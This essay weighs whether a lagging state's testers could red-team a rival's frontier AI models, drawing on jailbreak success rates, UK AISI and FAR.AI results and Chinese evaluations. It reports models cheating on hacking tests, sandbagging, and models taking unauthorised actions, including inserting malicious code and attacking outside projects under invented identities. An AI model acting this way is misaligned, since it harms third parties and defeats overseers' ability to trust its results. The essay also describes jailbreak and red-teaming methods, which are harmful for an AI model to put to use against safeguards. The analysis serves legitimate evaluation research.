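Robustness can be uneven across a single company's models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested an attack that Panfilov and colleagues also used, persuasion in a single message with no feedback or search. It succeeded in 3.00 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42 percent against Claude Fable 5, and 7.63 percent against the newer Fable 5.1, where it did almost as well as a full search. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed. The three models may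 not have faced identical sets of requests, so the comparison is rough, but an eighteen-fold increase in the success rate from Fable 5 to its successor is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness rises with ability.

These rates also look far lower than those on Panfilov and colleagues' curve, mainly because they are measured per attempt rather than per request. With 25 independent attempts at each request, 0.42 percent per attempt would become 10 percent per request, and 7.63 percent would become 86 percent. Attempts at the same request usually fail together, so the actual per-request rates would be lower. Still, a delegation could report "under 1 percent" and a host "10 percent" for the same test.

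### Attacks carried from one model generation to the next

A lagging state's experts could also develop attacks at home against models they can download, then replay them on the leading state's model. Mitra's study shows how well attacks transfer within one model family, across four generations of Gemma that Google released between 2024 and 2026.

The attacker was a program that combines harmful requests with known strategies and ways of disguising text. It keeps the most successful attack of each type and creates new ones from them. Mitra ran it three times against each model generation, then replayed each collection of attacks on the other three. The whole experiment took about 60 hours of computing on two machines, with a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. This is well within the means of any state that might take part in such an arrangement.

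| Target | Attacks developed on the target itself | Attacks replayed from other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59% | 49 to 52% |
| Gemma 2 | 46% | not given here |
| Gemma 3 | 69% | 44 to 46% |
| Gemma 4 | 34% | 14 to 18% |

Success rates did not fall steadily as the models improved. Gemma 3 was easier to break than the generation before it. Mitra suspects this is related to its new ability to handle images, though the data cannot rule out other causes. Access to the target model seems to matter, since replayed attacks developed elsewhere worked on Gemma 4 about half as often as attacks developed on the model itself. The replayed attacks may even have done worse than plain harmful requests. Mitra found that the search added only 7 to 14 percentage points to the success rate of plain requests, which implies that plain requests succeeded on Gemma 4 about 20 to 27 percent of the time,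 against 14 to 18 percent for the replayed attacks. This comparison is loose because the two figures come from different mixtures of requests. Still, a delegation that brings old attacks and has no time to adapt them should expect little from them.

The three runs against Gemma 4 also differed from each other. For cybercrime, the same program with a different random starting point succeeded 2.8 percent of the time in one run, 50 percent in another and 91.7 percent in the third. A delegation that ran the search once and got the first result would have reported that the model was nearly sound. Running the search three times from scratch takes few resources and would have corrected the mistake.

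Mitra's absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. When a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, re-judged 52 of the answers, the two judges mostly agreed on which were refusals but hardly at all on which were harmful (0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The larger judge flagged only half of the copyright answers as harmful, while the smaller one had flagged all of them. Because the attacking program stayed the same throughout, the study cannot show how a weaker attacker model compares with a stronger one.

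### Attackers that learn, specialise or work with people

Panfilov and colleagues' attackers started afresh on each request, so they could not use what had worked on earlier ones. Human testers routinely do this, and automated ones have started to. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a system that predicts which combinations of request and tactic are most likely to succeed and updates its predictions after every trial. Older systems combine requests and tactics at random and discard the results.

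This kind of learning should help a lagging state, since an attacker with experience of the target can rely less on its own ability. It would also help the leading state's testers, so both sides may succeed more often without the gap between them closing. It requires many trials on the target itself, so it depends on how much access the host allows.

The researchers removed the attackers' refusals but did not train them to break other models, so the curve describes only general-purpose models. A state that trains a model specifically to attack could end up with a better attacker than its exam score implies, and a government that cares about inspection would have a reason to do so. How far specialised training can offset a gap in general ability is an open question, and the answer probably depends on whether the developer has trained the target model against similar attackers.

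The most realistic attacker for an inspection is a person working with an AI model. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes how one operator used an AI agent from the security firm Dreadnode to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from known strategies, runs the attacks and scores the results. Much of this work is routine, and a model half a year behind the frontier can probably do it nearly as well as a frontier model. People can then spend their time on the ideas that the weaker model lacks.

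Panfilov and colleagues treat humans as attackers of fixed ability and warn that such attackers may become ineffective as models improve. But their experiment included no human attackers, and people's ability changes when they get new tools. The 674 attacks also measure speed, not skill, and if one agent drew them all from the same set of strategies, they amount to far fewer than 674 independent trials.

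## Have testers without a frontier model of their own broken the leading models?

The experiments with AI attackers mostly leave out human testers, but the United Kingdom has been collecting evidence about them since November 2023. No British company trains a leading model (Google DeepMind is in London, but its parent is American), yet the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the leading American ones. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had attacked. A state can therefore break a model that it could not have built. But Britain is an ally of the United States, and the institute works with the companies whose models it attacks, so a rival can't assume it would get the same results.

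### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's standard for jailbreaks is fairly demanding. Its jailbreaks reliably get forbidden answers across many requests, and the answers are nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. But the institute cautions that a high compliance rate does not show whether a novice could use the answers.

The institute's best-known figures compare two leading models released six months apart. In both cases the experts went after biological misuse, one of the fields that developers defend most heavily. The first model fell in 10 minutes to an attack that was already public. The second took over seven hours of expert work and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. Davies gave figures in his talk for two other comparisons, where the harder target took about 30 times and 10 times as long:

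| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Latest models from two providers | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Safeguard coverage was patchy even within a single field, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. UK AISI notes that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not. A lagging state's testers might find such gaps without matching the target's ability, because the weak point is the monitor.

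Davies calls expert time a rough metric, and it depends on who the experts are. It can still be used to estimate how much slower a foreign team could be and succeed. Five delegates working 40 hours a week on a three-week visit have 600 person-hours, so they could be about 85 times slower than the institute's experts and still break the seven-hour model. This assumes that a less skilled team is only slower, when it may never have the idea that the attack needs.

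The margin would also shrink quickly if defences kept improving at the same rate. Another fortyfold jump would bring the time the institute's experts need to about 280 hours, and one more would bring it to about 11,000. A delegation as good as the British team, with 600 hours, would therefore have enough time after one more jump but not after two. Two models are too few to establish a trend, however, and Davies expects attackers to keep developing better methods.

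A perfect record is also weaker evidence when it covers few systems. The institute had studied more than 30 systems by late 2025, but that total covers every kind of test, so it probably tested the safeguards of fewer. If it attacked ten systems and broke all ten, its true success rate on similar systems could still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it broke 30 out of 30, the rate would be at least 90 percent. Either rate is high enough that a failure to break a system would be some evidence of strong safeguards, but the institute has never reported such a failure.

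### What the 2026 tests found

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Since then its red team has published mainly on how models behave and how well monitors catch them. Some of its newer jailbreak results appear instead in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, so the companies whose safeguards failed choose what to include.

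In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes several rounds of testing in which the institute reported jailbreaks and the company improved its defences before the next attempt. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked over long tasks that the model carried out by itself, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and appeared to leave its hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

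OpenAI had searched for such attacks too, spending over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated red-teaming, or about 80 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for a year. The best universal jailbreak from this search barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks while jailbroken, compared with 83.6 percent normally. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10 percent of the time at first, and never after OpenAI added defences.

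The British government team took only hours to find attacks on a system whose developer had the model, the computing power and full knowledge of the defences. The card does not give the order of events, and the two efforts may have overlapped, so OpenAI's final fixes might have stopped some of the British attacks. Still, OpenAI evidently did not find everything first, despite owning the leading model. The defences may also have been weaker against hacking than against biological misuse. On OpenAI's own set of difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the harmful biology cases and 80.6 percent of the hacking cases.

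The institute's 2026 work on GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, instead measured what the models can do. UK AISI reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish, and that Mythos Preview did significantly better on such simulations than earlier models. Testers can run these tests without a comparable model of their own because the people who build a simulated network know where they put the weaknesses. But the results can mislead. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so someone has to review what the model did as well as its score.

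Such reading also uncovered behaviour more serious than cheating. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the misuse filters, so its own test had let a model act against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its evaluations. A lagging state would need to contain the leading model as well as find its flaws, at least if it ran the tests on its own systems.

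The institute then built a test around this kind of behaviour for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model faces a difficult hacking exercise, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulate everything it touches, so no real system is at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise, for instance by inventing identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

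OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, the company planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra never did. In the British simulations, UK AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests differ in many ways, and OpenAI warns that a zero on one test does not mean Astra will respect every boundary. But the outside team found a serious failure because it had written a different scenario from the developer's, and writing scenarios depends more on imagination and knowledge of past incidents than on having a leading model. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it, so it might behave differently in the real world.

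Astra seems to have been harder to jailbreak. Four private red-teaming organisations tried, with feedback showing which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is the clearest failure by outside testers so far. The criteria were strict, since a jailbreak had to get past the policies and leave the model able to do the harmful work, so lesser successes could go uncounted. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and then blocked them. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and they used the company's own attacker models. If those jailbreaks would have met the same criteria, and were still open when the four organisations were testing, then the outside teams missed something that insiders found. Neither point is clear from the card. In a case like this, a lagging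 state should expect its own failure to find a jailbreak to be weak evidence that none exists.

### How far public techniques go

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested models in a way closer to what an attacker without connections could do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's staff broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then sent four models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats, under identical conditions. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and rates each model by how much an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

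| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for hacking, $58 across every field |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, over $14,000 if one exists |

Any government could repeat the attacks on the two weaker models. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find the components of some of these attacks on public forums and code sites in about fifteen minutes. Recombining known components does not take a model as strong as the target, although grading so many answers requires a competent judge.

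The figures for the two stronger models need more care. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor and says that a model with no universal jailbreak listed has only withstood these particular attacks. The staff tested a representative sample of attacks and held some back. The prices apply to a low-effort attacker using this toolkit, and for some models an expert who learned from the first successes found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A sum of $14,000 may be an obstacle for a criminal working alone, but a government would hardly notice it. The lack of a jailbreak below that price is therefore weak evidence of what a government's own team, or a rival intelligence service, could find.

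The answer depends heavily on the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking within hours in the GPT-5.6 system it tested. The two teams probably faced different versions of the safeguards, because OpenAI kept patching them. They also differed in what they could see, and the institute invented new attacks while FAR.AI's toolkit recombined old ones. From FAR.AI's result alone, a reader might conclude that the model was well protected in every field.

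SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing the model with a list of harmless and high-risk biology prompts. The model refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 percent, and it answered 99 percent of the harmless ones. Astra later refused 82.9 percent of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio decides which prompts deserve a refusal, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them, so the results do not show that a third of dangerous requests get through. The testers needed biologists to write and sort the prompts, and a lagging state has biologists.

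### What Britain has and a rival lacks

The institute's testers get early and unusually deep access to models, talk with the developers, have a large budget, and can use the best commercial models. A rival's testers might lack these advantages, so Britain's record is evidence of what a lagging rival could do only to the extent that the institute would have succeeded without them.

**Access.** In an account of its work with the British and American institutes, OpenAI says it gave the British team several kinds of access for testing its biology safeguards, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the team could test the others separately. For GPT-5.6, the British institute saw the exact wording of the policies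 and, in real time, how the filters classified each message.

Suppose a system has three layers of defence, and each lets through one attempt in a hundred. Attackers who can see which layer stopped them can work on one at a time, and need about 300 attempts. Attackers who see only a refusal have to beat all three at once, which would take about a million attempts if the layers were independent. Real layers overlap and give away some clues, so the true advantage of seeing which layer stopped an attempt is smaller, but it is probably large against the best-defended models. OpenAI says that this visibility let its private testers probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would.

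Without that access, testers could still break weakly defended models, since the 10-minute attack was already public and FAR.AI's cheap attacks used public parts. Attacks on the best-defended models might take weeks instead of hours, or fail. But this access doesn't depend on having the better AI. Two states negotiating an inspection could agree to give the visitors the same access as the institute, and the visitors would then gain most of the British advantage here. The leading state might not agree to this.

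Early access probably matters less for finding flaws than for giving the developer time to fix them. It may also make the tester's job easier, because a prototype's defences are unfinished. A delegation that saw only released models would miss the flaws that are easy to find in prototypes, and would never see the models that worry it most.

**Talking with developers.** In the British rounds, the institute reported an attack, the company patched it, and the institute tried again. OpenAI says that working with private testers over several launches lets them learn its policies and refine their attacks. A delegation on a single visit would have none of this history, so it would spend its first days learning how the system behaves. It might also hesitate to report its best attacks, since the host would learn about the delegation's methods from each report.

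Developers also confirm the institute's jailbreaks by reproducing them, but a delegation's hosts could do the same for it. Outsiders cannot check much of the British record because the institute does not name the models in its trend figures.

**Money.** A large budget seems to be the least important of the four for finding any one jailbreak. Seven hours of an expert's time is cheap, and FAR.AI's easiest result took $24 of attacks. Even OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours would cost roughly a million dollars at an assumed price of a dollar or two an hour, which any state with an AI industry could pay. The institute's money pays for a permanent team that has attacked these systems for years, and a lagging state would need time as well as money to build one. Davies says the institute's methods grow more sophisticated each time the defences improve, which suggests that the team's experience matters.

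Britain does not train leading models, but its testers can use them, so it has no capability gap of the kind that matters for Panfilov and colleagues' curve. This access is the biggest difference between Britain's position and a rival's. The institute relies on AI models to grade answers in its biology and chemistry tests and to simulate the outside world in the test of Astra. Its engineers have used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform. A Chinese team would have to rely on Chinese models, which are four to seven months behind or more, at least for work it could not let its hosts see. OpenAI also says it is taking steps to restrict access to its advanced hacking tools by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

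Weaker tools would probably have only modestly reduced the British institute's jailbreak results from 2024 and 2025. The institute measures its jailbreaks in hours of expert time, which suggests that people led those attacks. The automated attack of February 2026 is harder to judge because it might depend on the models behind it. Weaker tools would do more harm to the institute's simulations. Astra already noticed mistakes in a simulation that the institute had built with the models available to it, and a weaker simulator would presumably make more.

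On the public indexes, a Chinese model of late 2026 is at least as capable as the American models that the British testers could use in 2025, when they broke everything they tried. Such a model would give the delegation all the help it needed against the models of 2025, but Astra seems to be much better defended, mostly because OpenAI worked on its defences.

A rival with ordinary access and its own models could probably repeat the easier half of the British results, those against weakly defended providers and in less protected fields. With the institute's access, it could probably also repeat a good part of the rest, but more slowly. Success is least certain against the newest and best-defended models, which even well-connected outsiders have begun failing to break.

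All of this evidence concerns jailbreaks. The institute's testers did much worse in its exercise with models that underperformed on purpose, even though they weren't up against a foreign government. If the main worry is that a model or its developer is hiding something, the British record is discouraging even with Britain's advantages.

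## What have Chinese testers learned about American models from outside?

American developers work with the British institute before they release a model. As far as is publicly known, they give Chinese research groups no such help, but several of these groups test American models as ordinary customers. Their testing is the closest existing case of a trailing rival testing the leader. The Chinese rankings broadly match Western ones, but the main Chinese evaluations rely on standard tasks and known attacks, while the British institute invents new attacks for the systems it tests.

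China's official counterpart to the British institute does little of this testing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. As of June 2025, it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. The evaluations come from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, the social enterprise Concordia AI, and a research institute in Beijing. A Chinese delegation would probably recruit from all three.

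### Shanghai AI Laboratory

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports tests, completed by 10 July 2025, of nine American models, eight Chinese and one French. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines) and collusion between models. For these risks, the lab uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines that should halt development or release if crossed.

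No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

Four of the American models were open-weight versions of Meta's Llama. The laboratory had only black-box access to the other five, which matter most here, through their developers' paid interfaces.

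The hacking test used CyBench, a public set of 40 professional-level puzzles in which the model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string. The laboratory ran the models in Inspect, the British institute's free test framework. Its scores, in percent, allow a comparison with two general tests, the MMLU-Pro exam and GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GAIA | CyBench |
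|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chinese) | 83.6 | 50.3 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9 | 52.7 | 22.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.3 | 60.0 | 22.5 |
| o4-mini | 81.5 | 61.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.9 | 36.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B (Chinese) | 78.0 | 26.1 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 34.6 | 17.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved ten of the 40 hacking puzzles, one more than the next-best model. With one run at each puzzle, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. DeepSeek-R1 also had the highest MMLU-Pro score, although it was 11 points behind o4-mini on GAIA. Panfilov and colleagues' curve is based on MMLU-Pro scores, so it would have predicted no disadvantage for a Chinese attacker against any of these American models.

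The absolute scores probably understate what the models could do. Each model got one run per puzzle and at most 30 messages, and many runs failed because they reached that limit. On GAIA, the same team had allowed 75 messages and five attempts. A model that solves a puzzle in one run out of five has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten runs. The team also ran Claude Sonnet 4 only with its reasoning mode off, although turning reasoning on raised Qwen-3-32B's score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. These choices distort the comparison between models less than the absolute scores, because most of them applied to every model.

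The laboratory also did not test the strongest American models available. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all on sale by July 2025, but it tested a smaller related model from each company. Its finding that "No evaluated model crosses the yellow line" therefore did not cover the models most likely to cross it.

The laboratory defines a model's safety score on the hacking puzzles as one minus its success rate. Llama 3.1 8B solved none, so it gets a perfect score because it can't hack, and it would get the same score if it agreed to try. The score therefore measures hacking ability, not whether the model's safeguards work.

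Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came out seven months later, covering 13 models and updating five of the seven risk areas. The American models now included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which were much closer to the top of their developers' ranges than those tested before. GPT-5.2 was about seven weeks old when the team stopped testing on 31 January and about nine weeks old when the report came out. The team was no slower than CAISI has been with Chinese models, even though CAISI can often download the models it tests.

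Liu and colleagues expanded their own benchmark of simulated hacking attacks to 32 environments. On the CyBench puzzles, they report that models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and rarely recovered from a mistake. UK AISI, by contrast, reported that in 2025 models began to complete hacking tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. The two teams used different tasks and not all the same models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But we would expect this kind of difference if the British team was better at eliciting the models' abilities.

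The Shanghai team has also studied questions that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 left out. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents pick up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools, how agents behave on a social network for AI agents, and whether models try to copy themselves when repeatedly threatened with termination. They also found that a model can become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its training examples are flawed. This finding helps explain how models go wrong, but it comes from retraining models, which an outside customer probably cannot do with a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5. It therefore reveals little about whether any American company's data has such flaws.

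Access matters even more for testing loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, done with non-public information about how the companies use them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The Shanghai team studied a related question, self-replication, but in models on sale. Whether an agent could run unnoticed inside OpenAI depends on OpenAI's monitoring, which a customer in Shanghai cannot see.

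### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI regularly compares many models instead of testing a few in depth. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each field it measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and it rates a model as riskier if it is more capable, less safe or both. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index had risen over the past year by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

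OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four fields. Risk from the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year, then fell in every field except loss of control. The steepest recent increases were in loss of control for xAI's Grok, an American model family, and in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan, a Chinese one.

In Concordia's biology tests, four models, including o4-mini, beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat them on DNA-cloning problems. UK AISI similarly reported in December 2025 that models outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Concordia evidently did not need special access or a stronger model of its own to make this comparison, because public benchmarks already include expert scores.

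Its safeguard results are also informative, although they come from fixed tests. On StrongReject, which combines harmful requests with 31 known jailbreak methods, only 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. On a biology test, 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of harmful prompts, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent. CAISI also used public jailbreaks to test GLM-5.2's safeguards, but it tailored the attacks in its hijacking test to each model.

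Concordia describes itself as independent, but it has working ties with developers. Five people from Concordia and three from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, wrote the risk guidelines in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). Concordia also helped write the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses, so the two organizations' evaluations probably share some blind spots. However, two American companies got the best safety results in Concordia's evaluation, which suggests that Concordia was not trying to flatter Chinese companies.

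According to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia's newsletter, the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, released in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. After version 2.0 of the platform launched in July, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of this rise may come from changes to the tests, since the platform had moved to a new version.

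### The Beijing institute's jailbreak tests

The Chinese evaluation closest to red-teaming is *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners. It covers 94 kinds of risk, from privacy to self-replication, and 22 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen. Tong and colleagues first gave the models plain requests, then attacked them with five well-known kinds of jailbreak.

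The attacks changed the rankings a lot. Meta's Llama models looked safe under direct requests, but under attack their failure rate rose several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. Tong and colleagues call this a "soft defence" that depends on spotting suspicious wording. Claude held up best, with DeepSeek and GPT level with it or close behind, while Gemini was less steady. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a blog summary and so a weaker source, reports attack success rates above 30 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick and a negligible rate for Claude. Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview did markedly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least on basic safety.

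In some tests, Claude gave harmful answers less often under attack than when asked directly. Tong and colleagues treat this as a sign of strong defence, and it probably is. But it also suggests that the attacks were poorly suited to Claude, perhaps because it recognises familiar jailbreaks. If so, the test was unlikely to find any weaknesses Claude has. Suppose, for illustration, that known methods expose one in five of the models that a skilled team could break. If a tester initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a skilled team could break a model, a failed attack using known methods should lower that estimate only to about 44 percent.

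Similarly, of the two models that UK AISI compared, only the weakly defended one was broken by a public attack. Published jailbreaks can identify weakly defended models, but they give almost no information about how hard it would be to break a well-defended one. Some published methods revise their prompts after each refusal, so a test that uses known methods can be adaptive in a limited sense. But none of these evaluations reports an extended effort by skilled people to break one particular American model with new attacks designed for its defences.

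### How far the rankings agree

Chinese and Western testers mostly agree on which American companies protect their models best. Concordia and the Beijing institute both put Claude near the top. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest frontier model on the center's own index. FAR.AI tested newer models and found a cheap universal jailbreak in a Gemini model but none in a Claude or GPT model.

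They agree less about DeepSeek. The Beijing ranking puts it next to GPT, but CAISI found that Chinese models generally resisted hijacking for fewer rounds than American ones. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that China Media Project researchers got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making explosives and poisons, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. The Beijing team tested newer DeepSeek models and a much wider range of risks, which may explain part of the difference. National bias could also contribute, though Tong and colleagues did report that DeepSeek's long-reasoning version was less safe than the base model.

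Side-by-side tests provide safety comparisons that developers' own documents usually lack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers publish capability scores, but few publish results on safety benchmarks. Even a simple test is more informative when someone other than the developer has run it on 22 models under the same conditions. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, says the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations build on global best practices. That seems fair for its range of tests, but less so for its effort at elicitation.

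The testing groups are small exceptions in a country whose companies publish little about safety. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have done more in private, and the review gives no comparable figure for American ones. But a government assembling a strong delegation could not tell from this record who in its industry is good at breaking models.

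### Tests that depend on the leader's permission

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, but the Shanghai laboratory still used official interfaces for every closed American model it tested in 2025. The restriction still leaves Chinese testers in a weak position, because either company would turn them away if it looked closely.

The company can also cut off anyone whose prompts look dangerous. Lingua Sinica reports that OpenAI closed the China Media Project's accounts after the researchers tried one of their prompts. If each harmful prompt had a 1 percent chance of getting an account closed, an account would last 100 prompts on average, and the 4,400 fixed prompts that Kaur equated with one good adaptive campaign would use up about 44 accounts. The Chinese evaluations managed to run many harmful prompts, so companies apparently enforce their rules unevenly. Testers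 who tried harder to break a model would probably attract more attention.

Access can also end for everyone abroad at once. In June 2026, a suspension barred foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had just introduced. Until the suspension ended, no Chinese team could legitimately repeat its tests on them. It applied by nationality, so it also covered Chinese researchers working abroad. An outside tester would most want to study a model in its first weeks, before many people rely on it.

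The dispute over distillation also threatens access. The Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) that the United States accuses China of using American models' answers to extract their abilities, and that China denies it. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium describes a newer Chinese argument that a ban on distillation is an unfair trade practice and evidence of American technological hegemony.

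Distillation and red-teaming look alike to the company, because in both cases a customer sends huge numbers of unusual prompts and saves all the answers. If a team ran the four kinds of attack from Panfilov and colleagues' experiment on all 400 HarmBench requests, with 25 attempts each, it would send up to 40,000 messages. A company looking for Chinese distillers has good reason to block such an account, and no easy way to know that it belongs to a safety researcher. Better defences against copying will therefore probably make outside testing harder too.

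Chinese officials have their own reasons to want good information about these models. The Associated Press reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and weaponize software flaws. But the versions customers get have filters and refusal training that increasingly target hacking. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory could still measure hacking ability by giving closed models the puzzles. A newer model might score low only because it refuses to attempt them, and the public cannot get a version without the safeguards.

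### An available test of skill

The Chinese evaluations so far can't show whether the testers were limited by skill or by access. A Chinese team might have found new jailbreaks in Claude if it had worked with Anthropic the way the British institute works with OpenAI, or it might have failed anyway.

Chinese testers could show what they are able to find by testing American open-weight models. The Shanghai laboratory has already tested Llama and Google's Gemma 3, and OpenAI has also published open-weight models. Testers could attack these models on their own machines for months without risking account closures. They could retrain them, examine their internals, and ask a neutral party to plant flaws for them to find. If they reported serious failures that the American developers had missed but could reproduce, the findings would be hard to dismiss, even if Washington distrusted the testers.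 These tests would not cover the filters and monitoring that companies run around their closed models, which in Britain's experience take up much of the testing effort.

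## What does a tester need, and which parts does a lagging state lack?

Even if the host grants the delegation as much access as the British institute gets, the delegates would still need an attacker model that doesn't refuse to write attacks, a judge model to grade the answers, computing power for long runs, skill in elicitation, specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer, and software to run and record the tests. A lagging state can supply most of this itself. The capability gap matters most for the attacker model, which could be their country's own model, an open-weight model from elsewhere, a leading model rented from the other side, or a copy of the target.

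### Choosing an attacker model

The delegates can rerun a successful attack by hand, so they can use attack ideas from a model they don't trust. Trust matters when the attacking model finds nothing, because the delegates can't tell whether the target is sound or the attacking model held back.

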